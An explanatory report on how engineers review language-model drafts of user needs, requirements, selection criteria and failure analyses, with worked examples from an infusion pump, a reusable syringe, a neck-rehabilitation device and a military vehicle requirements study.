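# Human review of AI-generated criteria and evaluations in engineering design

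## How engineers get from user needs to a chosen design

Engineering design turns a need into a product that people can make, test and use. Much of the work is writing down what users need, what the product must do, how engineers will compare rival ideas and what could go wrong. Large language models, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that generate text in response to a written request, now draft some of this material. In human review, people check and edit the models' raw output (text, lists or scores) before it enters the design record, the file of statements, tests and decisions from which a company builds its product.

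An infusion pump is a convenient example because its job is simple and its failures are serious. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) document *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) describes it as a device that pumps fluids into a patient in a controlled way. Some heart and blood-pressure drugs wear off so fast that a patient needs them continuously, and the flow can be as small as 0.1 millilitres an hour, according to *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*. These patients need a pump because nobody can push a syringe that slowly by hand.

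### From user need to requirement

A user need is what a patient, clinician or other user must be able to do or be protected from, with no technical solution in it. For the pump, one such need might read: "A nurse can give a patient a small, steady dose of a drug for many hours without staying at the bedside." Engineers cannot test that sentence as it stands. They turn it into requirements, which are testable statements of what the product must do, and they draw on law and risk analysis as well as on the need itself. One requirement might be: "The pump shall deliver fluid within 5% of the set rate at any setting from 0.1 to 100 millilitres an hour." (The 5% is invented, like the other example statements and scores for the pump below.)

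Most of the difficulty lies in translating user needs into specific requirements. FDA's *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) gave the example of "must be portable", which leaves the developer to settle the device's size and weight, shock resistance, moisture protection and operating temperature range. FDA withdrew the guidance in February 2026, when a new device regulation took effect (AABB, *FDA Implements Quality Management System Regulation for Medical Devices*, 2026), but its training slides on the new rule, Tartal's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, still use the example and follow a "portable" device through every step. The firm first writes the weight limit as 3 lb ± 1 kg, then notices the mixed units and corrects it to 3 lb ± 1 lb. A review team later realises that lifeguards and the Coast Guard will carry the device at sea with other equipment,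 so it must also fit inside a particular emergency bag, which nobody had listed as a requirement at the start.

### Concepts, criteria and the choice between them

A concept is a first, rough idea of a solution. One concept for the pump is a motor that turns a screw to push the plunger of a syringe. In another, rollers squeeze the fluid along a flexible tube. In a third, a stretched rubber balloon presses the fluid through a narrow tube without a motor. The FDA's pump guidance allows for all three.

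To choose among competing concepts, engineers need selection criteria, which are properties to compare them by, such as dosing accuracy. Unlike requirements, which every acceptable design must meet, criteria help engineers choose among designs that might all meet the requirements.

Two methods of comparison are common. In a Pugh chart, named after the British design engineer Stuart Pugh, the team picks one concept as the reference and marks each of the others as better (+), the same (S) or worse (−) on every criterion. One entry would be that the roller pump is worse than the syringe pump on dosing accuracy. In a weighted score, the team weights each criterion by importance and scores each concept on every criterion, here from 1 to 5, then multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results for each concept. The table applies both methods to the three pumps.

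| Criterion | Weight | Syringe pump (reference) | Roller pump | Balloon pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing accuracy | 3 | 5 | 4 (−) | 2 (−) |
| Warning of a blocked line | 2 | 4 | 4 (S) | 1 (−) |
| Low weight | 2 | 2 | 3 (+) | 5 (+) |
| Ease of carrying | 2 | 2 | 3 (+) | 5 (+) |
| **Pluses minus minuses** | | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | 31 | 32 | 28 |

The roller pump wins by either method. But "low weight" and "ease of carrying" are nearly the same property, and a careful reviewer might well remove the last row as a duplicate. The weighted totals would then be 27 for the syringe pump, 26 for the roller pump and 18 for the balloon pump, and the syringe and roller pumps would tie in the Pugh chart. If the reviewer instead kept all four rows and raised the weight of dosing accuracy from 3 to 5, the syringe pump would again have the highest weighted total, by 41 to 40.

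The pumps are the same in both cases, so whoever edits the list of criteria is helping to choose the pump, even if the task looks like tidying up. A draft that nobody edits can also affect the choice. If a model returns one idea in two wordings, that idea counts twice, even though no engineer decided that it should.

A one-point lead should not settle the choice by itself. Pugh meant teams to argue over the marks, drop weak concepts, improve promising ones and fill in the chart again. A team that treats the first tally as final is more likely to be misled by a criterion that doesn't belong.

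### Risk analysis, verification and validation

In risk analysis, the team looks for ways the design could cause harm. A common method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the team systematically lists and scores failure modes, the specific ways a product, or a step in its use, can go wrong. The FDA's pump guidance mentions users who strike a key twice by accident, so an entry might read, "The nurse strikes the 5 key twice, and the pump runs at 55 millilitres an hour instead of 5."

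The team scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and for detectability, where a high score means that the failure is hard to detect. The product of the three is the risk priority number, or RPN, which runs from 1 to 1,000. Say the double-struck key gets 10 for severity, because the overdose could kill, 6 for occurrence, and 2 for detectability, because the pump asks the nurse to confirm an unusual rate:

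RPN = 10 × 6 × 2 = 120

*Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) uses the same three numbers to show a weakness of the method. A fault that customers barely notice, with severity 2, occurrence 6 and detectability 10, also scores 120. For this reason, a 2019 handbook from the American and German car industries offers an alternative called Action Priority, a lookup table that gives severity the most influence and ranks the deadly failure high and the trivial one low.

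Verification is evidence that the design meets its stated requirements. An example for the pump is "Ten pumps ran for 24 hours at 0.1 millilitres an hour, and each stayed within 5% of that rate." Validation is evidence that the product does what its intended use calls for, such as "Twenty nurses set up production pumps on a mock ward and delivered the ordered doses through a night shift." Tartal describes verification as "I made the device correctly" and validation as "I made the correct device". In the portable example, the team verifies that the device fits into the packed emergency bag, then validates the design by having Coast Guard personnel carry production units and report on the weight. A device can pass every verification test and still fail validation if a requirement is wrong.

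US rules require makers of all devices except some of the lowest-risk ones to carry out and document these steps. Teams don't follow the steps strictly in order, since a risk found late sends them back to the requirements, and a new requirement can make them reconsider the chosen concept.

### Where language models do the drafting

AI can be part of a product or a tool for designing it, and this report is about its use as a design tool. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* deals with AI's possible place in a product. It describes a closed-loop system, in which a controller automatically adjusts an infusion in response to the patient's blood pressure. Such a controller need not use AI, but if it does, an error can reach the patient at once, so the designers have to provide alarms and perhaps a fallback to a fixed flow rate. By contrast, a language model that drafts a list of failure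 modes for a pump is not running when a nurse connects the pump to a patient. Its errors can do harm only if they enter the design record and stay there, and the person who reviews the draft is the safeguard against this.

*Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE* (Hess, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who write and manage requirements for a living about their use of generative AI. Of those who answered, 66% had used it to write specifications, more than half to elicit needs from users, 39% to check requirements and 14% to manage them. Respondents worked mostly in software and mostly in Europe, and only 57 of about 130 finished the questionnaire. They answered between November 2024 and March 2025, so the shares are probably higher by now. The threats they named most often were hallucination, meaning content that the model has made up, and overreliance, meaning accepting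 a model's output without the checking that its use calls for.

Research from 2025 and 2026 covers the other steps too. For user needs, *User Reviews as a Source for Usability Requirements* (2026) compares a model with two human raters on 300 app reviews. For concepts, *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (2025) describes a program that looks up handbooks, standards and past designs, then turns plain-language requirements into first ideas. *Predictive Prototyping* (2026) uses ChatGPT to evaluate concepts. For risk analysis, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) had four models draft failure modes for software that plans radiation treatment, as described in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*. *DUCTILE* (2026) applies models to engineering analysis, the calculations on which verification often depends,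 and *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) lists possible uses up to a product's release. In *Context Operations to Architecture Modelling Output from Large Language Models*, Marini and Krus (2026) survey much of this work and conclude that engineers must review the output carefully. Models can contribute least to validation, because it requires real users and a real product.

Drafting with AI also shifts effort from writing to reviewing. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025) raises the possibility that having many generated designs makes it harder for designers to select the best one. Lists of criteria and failure modes pose the same problem, because a model can produce a hundred lines in a minute and someone then has to judge each one.

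AI-generated requirements are hard to judge partly because a model can write a plausible requirement for an infusion pump that has no basis in the actual device. "The pump shall sound an alarm within 30 seconds of a blockage" is testable and sounds like something from a standard. At 0.1 millilitres an hour, though, the pump moves less than a thousandth of a millilitre in 30 seconds. Whether that raises the pressure enough to trigger the alarm depends on how far the pump's tubing stretches and where the engineers have set the alarm threshold. That information is in the company's files, which a model given only a short prompt does not have. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) reports that critical knowledge about medical devices is often in design documents, risk files, test reports and complaints, so prompting alone can support early brainstorming but is weak for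 safety analysis. *Generative large language models in engineering design* (Chiarello, Barandoni and colleagues, 2024) mapped possible uses of these models across 15,355 design papers and warned that errors are riskier because the output is typically "well-formatted and persuasive", especially for less experienced designers.

### The five operations of review

A reviewer can do five things to a draft: read it, prune it, reorganise it, rescore it and add what is missing.

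The reviewer does more than proofread, comparing each item with its source, whether that is a user need, a regulation or a test report on the device. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as reviewers, giving them a description of the problem and 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Each model ran 100 times, and the faults it reported were compared with those that three human evaluators had agreed on. In the median run, Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, caught half of the ambiguous requirements but missed 89% of the incorrect ones, which misstate the need behind them. It never caught a fault of necessity, but this is weak evidence because the published rates imply that the set held only one unnecessary requirement, against about nine incorrect ones. The difference between ambiguity and correctness is more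 informative, because ambiguity is visible in the sentence itself, while an incorrect requirement can read well until someone compares it with the need. Stronger models have come out since, and a better prompt might have helped, but newer models did not always do better in this test. GPT-5 caught 47% of all faults in its median run, and the later GPT-5.5 caught only 30%.

Pruning is the removal of items that are duplicate, irrelevant, vague, unsupported or wrong. The pump table shows the effect that one duplicate left in the list can have, but it is just as easy to delete an item that only looks like a duplicate. The FDA's tables of pump hazards list a wrong keypad entry three times, each with a different cause: a stuck key, a failure in the circuit that should filter out a bouncing key contact, and a user pressing the key twice. A hasty reviewer would keep one line and delete the other two,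 even though the causes need different remedies. For example, a screen that asks the nurse to confirm the dose does not repair a faulty circuit.

Other items are sound but in the wrong place. Reorganising means merging, splitting or regrouping them, or moving them to the right level of detail or stage of design. In an example from the FDA's 1997 guidance, a concept document calls for a machined aluminium case, which is a solution rather than a need. The developers should find out why someone asked for it. The reason might be electrical shielding or strength, or only that a competitor's product has one. If there is a real need, that need becomes a requirement, and aluminium becomes one possible way to meet it.

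Rescoring is changing the marks, weights or risk scores in the draft. Reviewers of model-written FMEAs can expect to do a lot of it. According to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), models speed up the writing of failure modes, causes and effects, but their estimates of severity, occurrence and detection are inconsistent. The RPN is the product of these three scores, so small inconsistencies in each can change it a lot. If a model scores all three at 5 on one run and 6 on the next, the RPN rises from 125 to 216.

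Adding what is missing is the hardest of the five, because people can see a wrong item and dispute it, but a list with an omission still looks complete. The length of a list doesn't show whether it is complete either. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that published analyses of radiosurgery, a tightly focused form of radiation treatment, identify from 86 to 409 failure modes. Some of that spread may come from differences in scope, but a person who had only the list of 86 would not notice anything missing.

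Omissions found late are expensive to fix. The 1997 guidance describes an X-ray system in which software controlled the exposure. The design was nearly finished when risk analysis uncovered several failure modes that could overexpose the patient, and the developers had to add a costly independent timer. To find such gaps earlier, a reviewer has to consult sources outside the draft. The FDA tells pump makers to treat its hazard tables as examples only and to search complaints, recall databases, user feedback and the published literature for more hazards. It also recommends that they submit a separate argument that their hazard analysis is complete.

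## Selection criteria for a reusable syringe

*From Concept to Manufacturing* (Picard, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) included an early test of whether a language model can write selection criteria. The researchers tried a range of engineering tasks on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images as well as text. For concept selection, they used a case from the textbook *Product Design and Development*, in which a medical supply company hires a design firm to develop "a reusable syringe with precise dosage control for outpatient use". Outpatients are treated without a hospital stay, so many would inject themselves at home. The researchers compared the model's answers with the textbook's, which include seven sketched concepts, labelled A to G, seven selection criteria and a Pugh chart.

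GPT-4V came out in September 2023 and is far behind current models, so the experiment is out of date. It is still useful because the paper includes the model's raw list of criteria.

### The list and the empty chart

The first prompt contained the brief and a request for criteria to use in early-stage concept selection. GPT-4V returned 25 criteria under ten headings, from safety and biocompatibility (whether a material is safe in contact with the body) to scalability. The textbook's seven criteria are ease of handling, ease of use, readability of settings, dose metering accuracy, durability, ease of manufacture and portability.

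All seven of the textbook's criteria have a counterpart in the model's list. For example, the model's "clear markings and indicators for dosage" corresponds to the textbook's readability of settings. The model also listed criteria that the textbook omits, including cleaning, which clearly matters for a reusable syringe. Picard and colleagues concluded that GPT-4V could generate criteria equivalent to those from traditional methods, though its output might need refinement, such as sorting subcriteria into categories. The case comes from a published textbook and may have been in the model's training data, which makes the match weaker evidence for that conclusion.

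The second prompt included the seven sketches and asked for a Pugh chart with concept D as the reference. GPT-4V explained how such a chart works and laid out the table correctly, but it filled in only the zeros for concept D, which compare the reference with itself. It would fill in the other cells only with hypothetical values because it had too little information about each concept. The researchers considered this a limitation and thought that fuller descriptions might have helped.

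For a reviewer, though, a blank cell is safer than an invented plus sign, which looks the same as a considered one. Leaving cells blank was also reasonable given GPT-4V's results in another of the paper's experiments. Without the students' handwritten captions, it matched only about half of the rough milk frother sketches to the right written descriptions.

The second prompt also supplied the textbook's seven criteria instead of the model's own 25, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the model's unedited list goes into a chart.

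### Successors on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the syringe task on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest successor, which shares two authors with the original, is *AI Judges in Design* by Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues (2026). They had the OpenAI models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 rate sketches of milk frothers and smartphone holders from 1 to 6, usually after showing them nine designs that experts had already rated. These models did return scores. In one run on creativity, o3 differed from the two experts by an average of 1.29 and 1.08 points, while the experts differed from each other by 1.26. The models did worst on usefulness, the quality on which the experts agreed most and probably the one an engineer cares about most.

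Other recent work also uses models to compare designs. In *TO-Agents* (2026), a model judge tended to give middling scores, often a 3 out of 5 where human reviewers gave a 2. *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) gives a model four views of each design over a grid of 100 mm squares, so it can estimate sizes by counting squares. These views are much better input than a hand sketch, but the workflow still leaves the final choice to human experts.

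### Editing the 25 criteria

The edit below is the author's illustration and was not part of the experiment. It assumes the engineer has only the brief and the sketches. Another engineer would decide some lines differently. "Requirement" marks a line that every concept must now meet and that is no longer used to compare them. "Later" marks a line that is sensible but that nobody can judge yet.

| | GPT-4V's criterion, shortened | Decision | Reason |
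|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biocompatible, does not react with the drug | Requirement | No concept may fail it, and a sketch does not show the material |
| 2 | Prevents overfilling and accidental discharge | Split | Overfilling belongs with dose accuracy (7); accidental discharge stays as a criterion |
| 3 | Prevents cross-contamination | Requirement | The brief does not say whether patients may share a syringe |
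| 4 | Suits patients with different levels of dexterity | Keep: ease of use | A sketch gives a first idea, a mock-up a better one |
| 5 | Clear dose markings | Keep: readability of settings | The size and place of the scale are visible |
| 6 | Ergonomic grip | Keep: ease of handling | Overlaps with 4 unless it covers only holding the syringe |
| 7 | Precise measurement | Keep: dose accuracy | Also needs a minimum |
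| 8 | Little dead space | Later | The fluid left behind after an injection depends on exact dimensions |
| 9 | Consistent dose every time | Merge with 7 | Tests can separate the two, but a sketch can't |
| 10 | Withstands repeated use | Keep: durability | Thin or sliding parts are visible |
| 11 | Resists breakage or malfunction | Merge with 10 | Nearly the same property |
| 12 | Long shelf life | Later | Depends on materials and packaging |
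| 13 | Easy to take apart for cleaning | Keep: ease of cleaning | The engineer can count the parts |
| 14 | Suits common sterilisation methods | Requirement | Reuse depends on it |
| 15 | All parts get clean and sterile | Requirement | Combine with 14 |
| 16 | Affordable to produce, with no loss of quality | Merge with 24 | Other lines already cover quality |
| 17 | Lasts long enough to beat single-use syringes on value | Delete | Repeats 10 and 16 |
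| 18 | Compatible with various drugs | Requirement | Someone must first name the drugs |
| 19 | Fits needles and vials | Requirement | A standard fitting settles it |
| 20 | Sustainable or recyclable materials | Later | Nobody has chosen the materials |
| 21 | Little waste | Delete | All seven concepts are reusable, so it hardly separates them |
| 22 | Compact | Keep: portability | Visible if the sketch has a scale |
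| 23 | No leakage or contamination in storage | Requirement | No concept may fail it |
| 24 | Suits mass production | Keep: ease of manufacture | The number and shape of parts give a rough idea |
| 25 | Room for future upgrades | Delete | No user need behind it |

The edit leaves nine criteria: the textbook's seven, plus ease of cleaning and protection against accidental discharge. Without the edit, a sturdy concept could earn three plus signs for durability (lines 10, 11 and 17), and cleaning and contamination would count four times (lines 3, 13, 14 and 15).

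Line 3 shows why an editor sometimes has to ask the client how the product will be used. If each patient keeps a syringe, the main worry is that the patient won't clean it properly. If a clinic uses the same syringe on different patients, blood-borne infection is a central risk, and the firm might reasonably ask whether the product should be reusable at all.

The list also omits needle injuries and dosing errors. It mentions needles only once, as an accessory that the syringe should fit, but they could prick the patient, a child who finds the syringe or whoever empties the bin. Air in the barrel could displace part of the dose, and a dose setting could shift while the syringe is in a handbag. The needle could block halfway through an injection without the patient noticing, or the patient could forget the injection and repeat it. A patient could also fill the syringe with the wrong strength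 of a drug such as insulin, which comes in several concentrations.

The textbook's seven criteria also omit these hazards, most of which belong in the risk analysis, where each can get its own remedy. Two of the hazards might also help engineers choose between concepts at this stage, because some sketches may leave room for a needle shield or a lock on the dose setting and others may not. An engineer who worked only from the model's list probably wouldn't look for either feature.

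### Minimum requirements and tradeable criteria

Laws and standards set many minimum requirements for medical devices, and a design that fails one can't make up for it with other strengths. A syringe whose barrel leaches a toxic chemical is unacceptable, however easy it is to carry. Selection criteria can be traded off against each other, so a team may accept a slightly bulkier syringe to get clearer dose markings.

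A weighted score can hide a failure on an essential criterion, because high scores on other criteria can make up for it. Suppose a team scores two syringes from 1 to 5 on dose accuracy, ease of use, portability and sterilisation, with equal weights. The first gets 4, 5, 5 and 1, because steam warps it, and the second gets 4, 3, 3 and 4. The first wins by 15 to 14, although nobody can safely reuse it. If the team had checked sterilisation before scoring, it would have dropped the first syringe or changed the material.

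Some properties serve as both a pass/fail limit and a basis for comparison. If the drug allows a dosing error of at most 5%, a syringe that is off by 8% fails, but the team can still compare one that is off by 2% with one that is off by 4%. The team can't measure the error of a sketch, so at this stage it can only ask whether any feature, such as a cavity that cleaning fluid can't reach, would stop the concept from meeting a minimum requirement.

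GPT-4V had more trouble with fixed limits than with loose preferences. Picard and colleagues gave it a chart of materials and asked which had a density between 7 and 10 tonnes per cubic metre and a stiffness above 100 gigapascals. In all three runs, it included titanium alloys, which are too light, or a tungsten carbide composite, which is too heavy, and omitted copper alloys, which qualify. When they asked for a material for a stiff, light beam without giving numbers, it made sensible suggestions every time.

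In computer optimisation, a constraint is a minimum requirement and an objective is a property that can be traded off against others. Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026), in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, had language models write the constraints and objectives for a quadcopter and a line-following robot, so that engineers could inspect and correct them before an algorithm chose the components. When the language models chose the components directly, the researchers could not verify that any of the 30 designs were feasible. The algorithm's designs are guaranteed to be feasible, but only under the constraints that someone has written down, so if everyone forgot to list the risk of needle-stick injury for a syringe, the algorithm would not account for it.

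### Ten neck devices and five experts

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) divided the work differently in *A Generative AI-Driven Industrial Design Framework for Human–GenAI Co-Creation*. They designed a portable device for cervical spine rehabilitation that supports the neck with three small air chambers. The team gathered product specifications, user reviews, patents and standards, and GPT-5.1 Thinking turned them into a prompt for the image generator Midjourney. People reviewed the images and had Midjourney redraw them until they had ten concepts, A1 to A10. The researchers wrote the selection criteria themselves and used GPT-5.1 only to make the wording consistent.

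The framework treats standards as mandatory requirements and introduces them before anyone draws a concept, so they stay out of the trade-offs. But the list of standards could have used another review. One of the five covers instruments used with surgical implants, although the neck device stays outside the body. All five also have codes that mark voluntary standards in China, so a manufacturer would still have to find out which rules are mandatory for the product. People had compiled and checked this list, so doubtful entries in a design record don't always come from a model.

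The experts compared the concepts on six criteria:

| Criterion | What it covered | Better when | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Form, colour, material, finish, interface | High | 0.173 |
| Technology | Structure, seams, translucency of the material | High | 0.127 |
| Society | Fit to the body, situations of use, detailing | High | 0.202 |
| Economy | Complexity of parts, surface decoration | Low | 0.133 |
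| Environment | Texture and grain of the material, how parts connect | Low | 0.179 |
| Ethics | Range of adjustment, sensory stimulation | High | 0.186 |

An engineer would also want to edit this list. Each line combines several properties, and range of adjustment seems to belong with fit to the body more than with ethics. The experts also worked from generated pictures, which show a surface's texture but not its material. No line directly covers whether the device would help a sore neck or could injure it.

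The five experts came from industrial design, product design, medical device development, ergonomics and generative design. Each rated every concept on every criterion in words, on a nine-step scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high". The ranking then took four steps:

1. A conversion table turned each word into two ranges of numbers, one for the concept and one against it, to preserve some of the expert's doubt. "Very high" became 0.75 to 0.85 for and 0.05 to 0.15 against.
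2. The researchers combined the five sets of ratings, giving each expert a weight between 0.1 and 0.3 according to experience.
3. A formula set the weights of the criteria. A criterion got more weight if its ratings varied widely between concepts and did not repeat the pattern of another criterion.
4. For each concept, the researchers calculated the distance D⁺ from an imaginary concept with the best rating on every criterion, and the distance D⁻ from one with the worst. The final score was D⁻ / (D⁻ + D⁺), so a higher score is better.

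The third step reduces double counting, but its weights do not measure how much each criterion matters to patients. If all ten concepts were equally likely to hurt someone, a safety criterion would get almost no weight. The fourth step allows trade-offs between all the criteria, which is another reason to check minimum requirements first.

A9 ranked first with a score of 0.249 / (0.249 + 0.092) = 0.730, ahead of A5 with 0.684 and A10 with 0.674. This order looks like an error, because A10 should not rank below A5 when the panel's combined ratings put it ahead on all six criteria. Recalculating from those ratings gives the published distances if high ratings on economy and environment count as good, but the study defines low ratings as better on both. With those two criteria corrected and the same weights, A10 ranks first with about 0.97 and A9 second with about 0.88.

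When Chen and colleagues replaced the ranges with plain numbers from 1 to 9, A10 came first and A9 second. They took the difference as a sign that the ranges capture the experts' doubt better, but the reversed criteria are a more likely explanation.

### What agreement among the experts shows

The researchers also ranked the concepts separately for each expert and compared these rankings with the group's. The top-five overlap is the share of the group's five best concepts that are also among an expert's five best. It was 1.00 for three experts and 0.80, or four of the five concepts, for the other two. Any two experts put most pairs of concepts in the same order, and the two who agreed least did so for about three quarters of the pairs.

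The experts seem to have seen much the same strengths and weaknesses. A5, A9 and A10 were in every expert's top five, so a team could drop the weakest concepts with some confidence that the choice didn't depend on one person's taste.

The overlap figure is weaker evidence for the winner because it ignores order. A9 came first for two experts, A10 for two others and A5 for the fifth. The two experts who favoured A9 held half of the total weight. Some overlap is also expected by chance, since two random choices of five concepts from ten share half their members on average and reach 0.80 or more about one time in ten. Each expert's ratings also went into the group ranking, which raises the overlap.

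Comparing rankings cannot reveal a mistake that they all share. The individual rankings used the same procedure as the group's, so they probably have the same two criteria backwards, and the overlap was still high. *Exploring Human and Language Model Alignment in Perceived Design Similarity* (2025) raises a related concern that a model's design ratings can fall within the range of human ratings while its reasoning and biases stay hidden.

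The five experts also looked at the same pictures, which can hide many faults. When the team turned A9 into a 3D model, it found walls with no thickness, buttons fused to the housing and air vents that were only dents in the surface. The conversion software may have introduced some of these faults, but the experts' ratings could not have revealed them either way. The team acknowledges that it lacks broader evidence from users and from the engineers who would have to make the device. Validation with patients is needed to find out whether A9 or A10 would help anyone's neck.

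## Requirements for a ground vehicle and user needs for a children's device

Engineers write user needs and requirements before they choose selection criteria, so a mistake at that stage affects every concept. Two studies used language models for this work. In one, models wrote requirements for a military ground vehicle from a short description. In the other, a model identified user needs from interviews with clinicians about a heart rate detector for newborns.

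### The Bulldog benchmark

*Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) uses a teaching case from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains people who buy equipment for the US military. Faculty there had invented Bulldog, an unmanned ground vehicle that finds and neutralises threats such as landmines. A team of systems engineers, whose job is to make the parts of a complex product work together, had written many of the documents a real programme would need. The researchers divided these documents into 52 passages of one or two paragraphs and treated them as the correct answers.

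For each passage, they wrote a prompt asking for the same content and gave it to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude. They put the same introduction before every prompt, instructing the model to act as a systems engineer with over 30 years of experience and describing the vehicle and three of its missions. In one mission, Bulldog keeps a laser on an enemy vehicle for 5 to 10 seconds so that an AC-130 gunship can attack it. The introduction contained nothing about cost, climate or how long the vehicle should run without supplies. The models answered each prompt without seeing their other answers.

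The researchers wrote each prompt in three versions. In the prompt about rail transport, the first version asked for a threshold (the minimum acceptable value) and an objective (the value the buyer hopes for). The second version also asked for a brief explanation of how the requirement helps soldiers. The third added a limit of four sentences. They then scored how closely each model's 52 answers resembled the experts' passages, using a measure called MAUVE that ranges from 0 to 1.

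| Version of the prompt | Claude | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: content only | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Second: more detail on content | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 |
| Third: fixed length as well | 0.9932 | 0.9749 | 0.9137 |

### What MAUVE measures

MAUVE compares two collections of text. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers that reflects its wording and content, and an algorithm sorts the texts into clusters of similar ones. Let P(i) be the share of the human texts in cluster i and Q(i) the share of the machine texts. A standard measure of the gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

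KL = Σ P(i) × log(P(i) / Q(i))

The divergence is zero when the shares match in every cluster. It is infinite if a cluster contains human text but no machine text, so MAUVE compares each collection with blends of the two. The final score falls if the machine writes things that people wouldn't or misses things that they do write.

The scores rose sharply once the prompts fixed the length of the answers. Until then, the lengths had varied widely, perhaps partly because the introduction included an instruction to be verbose. Topcu and colleagues interpreted the increase as a sign that a model needs expert guidance. A simpler explanation is that the score is very sensitive to length. The researchers had also set the limits to match the experts' own passages, which an engineer starting from scratch would not have.

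A high score is weak evidence of quality because MAUVE compares the collections as wholes. Shuffling the 52 answers, so that the paragraph on rail transport appeared under the question about cost, would not change the score. Changing a price in one answer from $0.60 million to $383 million would barely affect it. The measure also needs at least 50 texts and preferably well over 100, so 52 is too few for the differences between the models to mean much. Topcu and colleagues warn that the scores don't rank the models by quality.

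Human-style ratings can better separate polish from substance. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) tested small and mostly older models, and most of the specifications they generated scored 4 or 5 for clarity but only 2 or 3 for fidelity and conciseness.

### Requirements defined too early

The Bulldog researchers assessed quality by manually comparing the highest-scoring set, Claude's answers to the third version, with the experts' passages. Two people coded the differences independently, a third combined their findings, and the team then searched for counterexamples. The coders knew that a model had written the answers, which may have made them quicker to see faults. The team grouped its findings into three failure modes.

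One problem was that Claude defined requirements too early. Many of the passages belonged to a Capability Description Document, which sets out what users need before engineers settle the requirements. In one case, Claude was asked to write a very brief environmental attribute. The experts had written that the system must comply with US environmental regulations and international treaties. Claude instead wrote that the vehicle shall operate from −20 to +60 °C and in sandstorms, rain, snow, fog and "adverse weather".

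Nothing in the prompt supports either temperature. If the army sends Bulldog to the Arctic, −20 °C is too mild, and if it uses the vehicle only in the desert, it may pay for battery heaters it doesn't need. The list also looks complete but omits humidity and salt spray, and nobody can test for "adverse weather" until someone defines it. More than half of 35 broadly similar prompts produced "shall" statements without proper limits or support.

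The prompt was vague, so the example is less clear-cut than it looks. The experts wrote about protecting the environment from the vehicle, while Claude wrote about protecting the vehicle from the environment. Topcu and colleagues accept that Claude's reading fits the US Department of Defense's use of the term. The word "shall" is not a reliable warning sign either, because several of the experts' passages use it.

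A reviewer should ask which need the limit comes from and who worked out the number. If nobody can answer, the statement should go back to being a need, such as "The vehicle must work wherever the army sends it", until someone has listed the places.

Another prompt asked how Bulldog should share data with other forces. The experts wanted target data to arrive and contact with the gunship to be made in under 10 seconds. Claude left out the gunship and instead required unmanned vehicles to exchange data over 10 km, and ideally 50 km. This time the introduction contained the relevant facts, so a reviewer who reread it could have caught the omission.

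### Unsupported numbers

The second failure mode is a number with no analysis to support it. When the researchers asked for the cost of one vehicle, Claude gave a threshold of $383 million and an objective of $351 million. The experts' figures were $600,000 and $500,000. Claude's threshold was more than 600 times the experts' and about 25 times the price of an M1 Abrams tank. It still came with a fiscal year and a rationale, as a real estimate would.

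A separate prompt asked for the total cost of owning the whole fleet. Claude set the threshold at $25 million, while the experts set it at $3.5 billion. A fleet can't cost less to buy and run than one of its vehicles costs to buy, so a reviewer who compared Claude's two answers could tell that at least one was wrong without any knowledge of military vehicles.

The set-up made such errors more likely. Claude didn't see its first answer when it wrote the second, and the prompts required specific figures without supplying any data. The introduction also banned phrases such as "as an AI language model", with which models of that period often began warnings about their limits. Topcu and colleagues found it worrying that Claude neither declined nor warned the user, but a fairer test of this would have allowed it to leave a figure blank.

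Bulldog is fictional, so the experts' $0.60 million isn't a measured price either, though it is at least plausible for a small vehicle. Unsupported numbers are harder for a reviewer to catch when they are plausible. Anyone who knows the price of a tank will reject $383 million, but $0.9 million might have entered the design record with just as little support. The reviewer therefore has to ask for the calculation, quotation or comparable product behind every number, including the ones that look right, and check that related numbers are consistent.

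### Overspecification

In the third failure mode, the model adds demands that sound useful but that nobody asked for. For logistics, the experts chose operational availability, the share of time for which the vehicle is ready to use:

Availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time + waiting time for parts and transport)

All three times are averages. A vehicle that runs for 80 hours between failures, takes 5 hours to repair and waits 15 hours for parts has an availability of 80 / 100 = 0.80, which is the experts' threshold. Their objective was 0.95.

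Claude required the vehicle to operate for 96 hours without new supplies, and ideally for 336 hours (two weeks). It mentioned the same three time figures in its rationale but never connected them to the 96 hours. Nothing in the introduction called for two weeks without refuelling, which might require a much larger tank or battery and make the vehicle heavier and harder to transport.

To protect troops, the experts asked for a probability of detecting mines above 0.95, with an objective above 0.99. Claude required the vehicle to "mitigate loss of all protected items", which included civilians and infrastructure, and listed natural disasters and disease among the threats. A mine-clearing vehicle can do little to protect against disease, and no test could show that it had met the requirement.

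For each such line, a reviewer can ask who wants it, what users would lose if it were removed, and what test would show that the product meets it. The 96-hour figure would also fail the questions about early requirements and unsupported numbers. Topcu and colleagues note that the three failure modes often occur together, so a reviewer needn't spend long classifying a bad line.

### Tasks the models did well

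Claude followed formatting instructions well. It supplied a threshold and an objective when asked and stated costs in the dollars of a given year, as a professional would. It also summarised background well. Its paragraph on how Bulldog would help a military commander differed from the experts' mainly in emphasis, and the researchers considered it passable.

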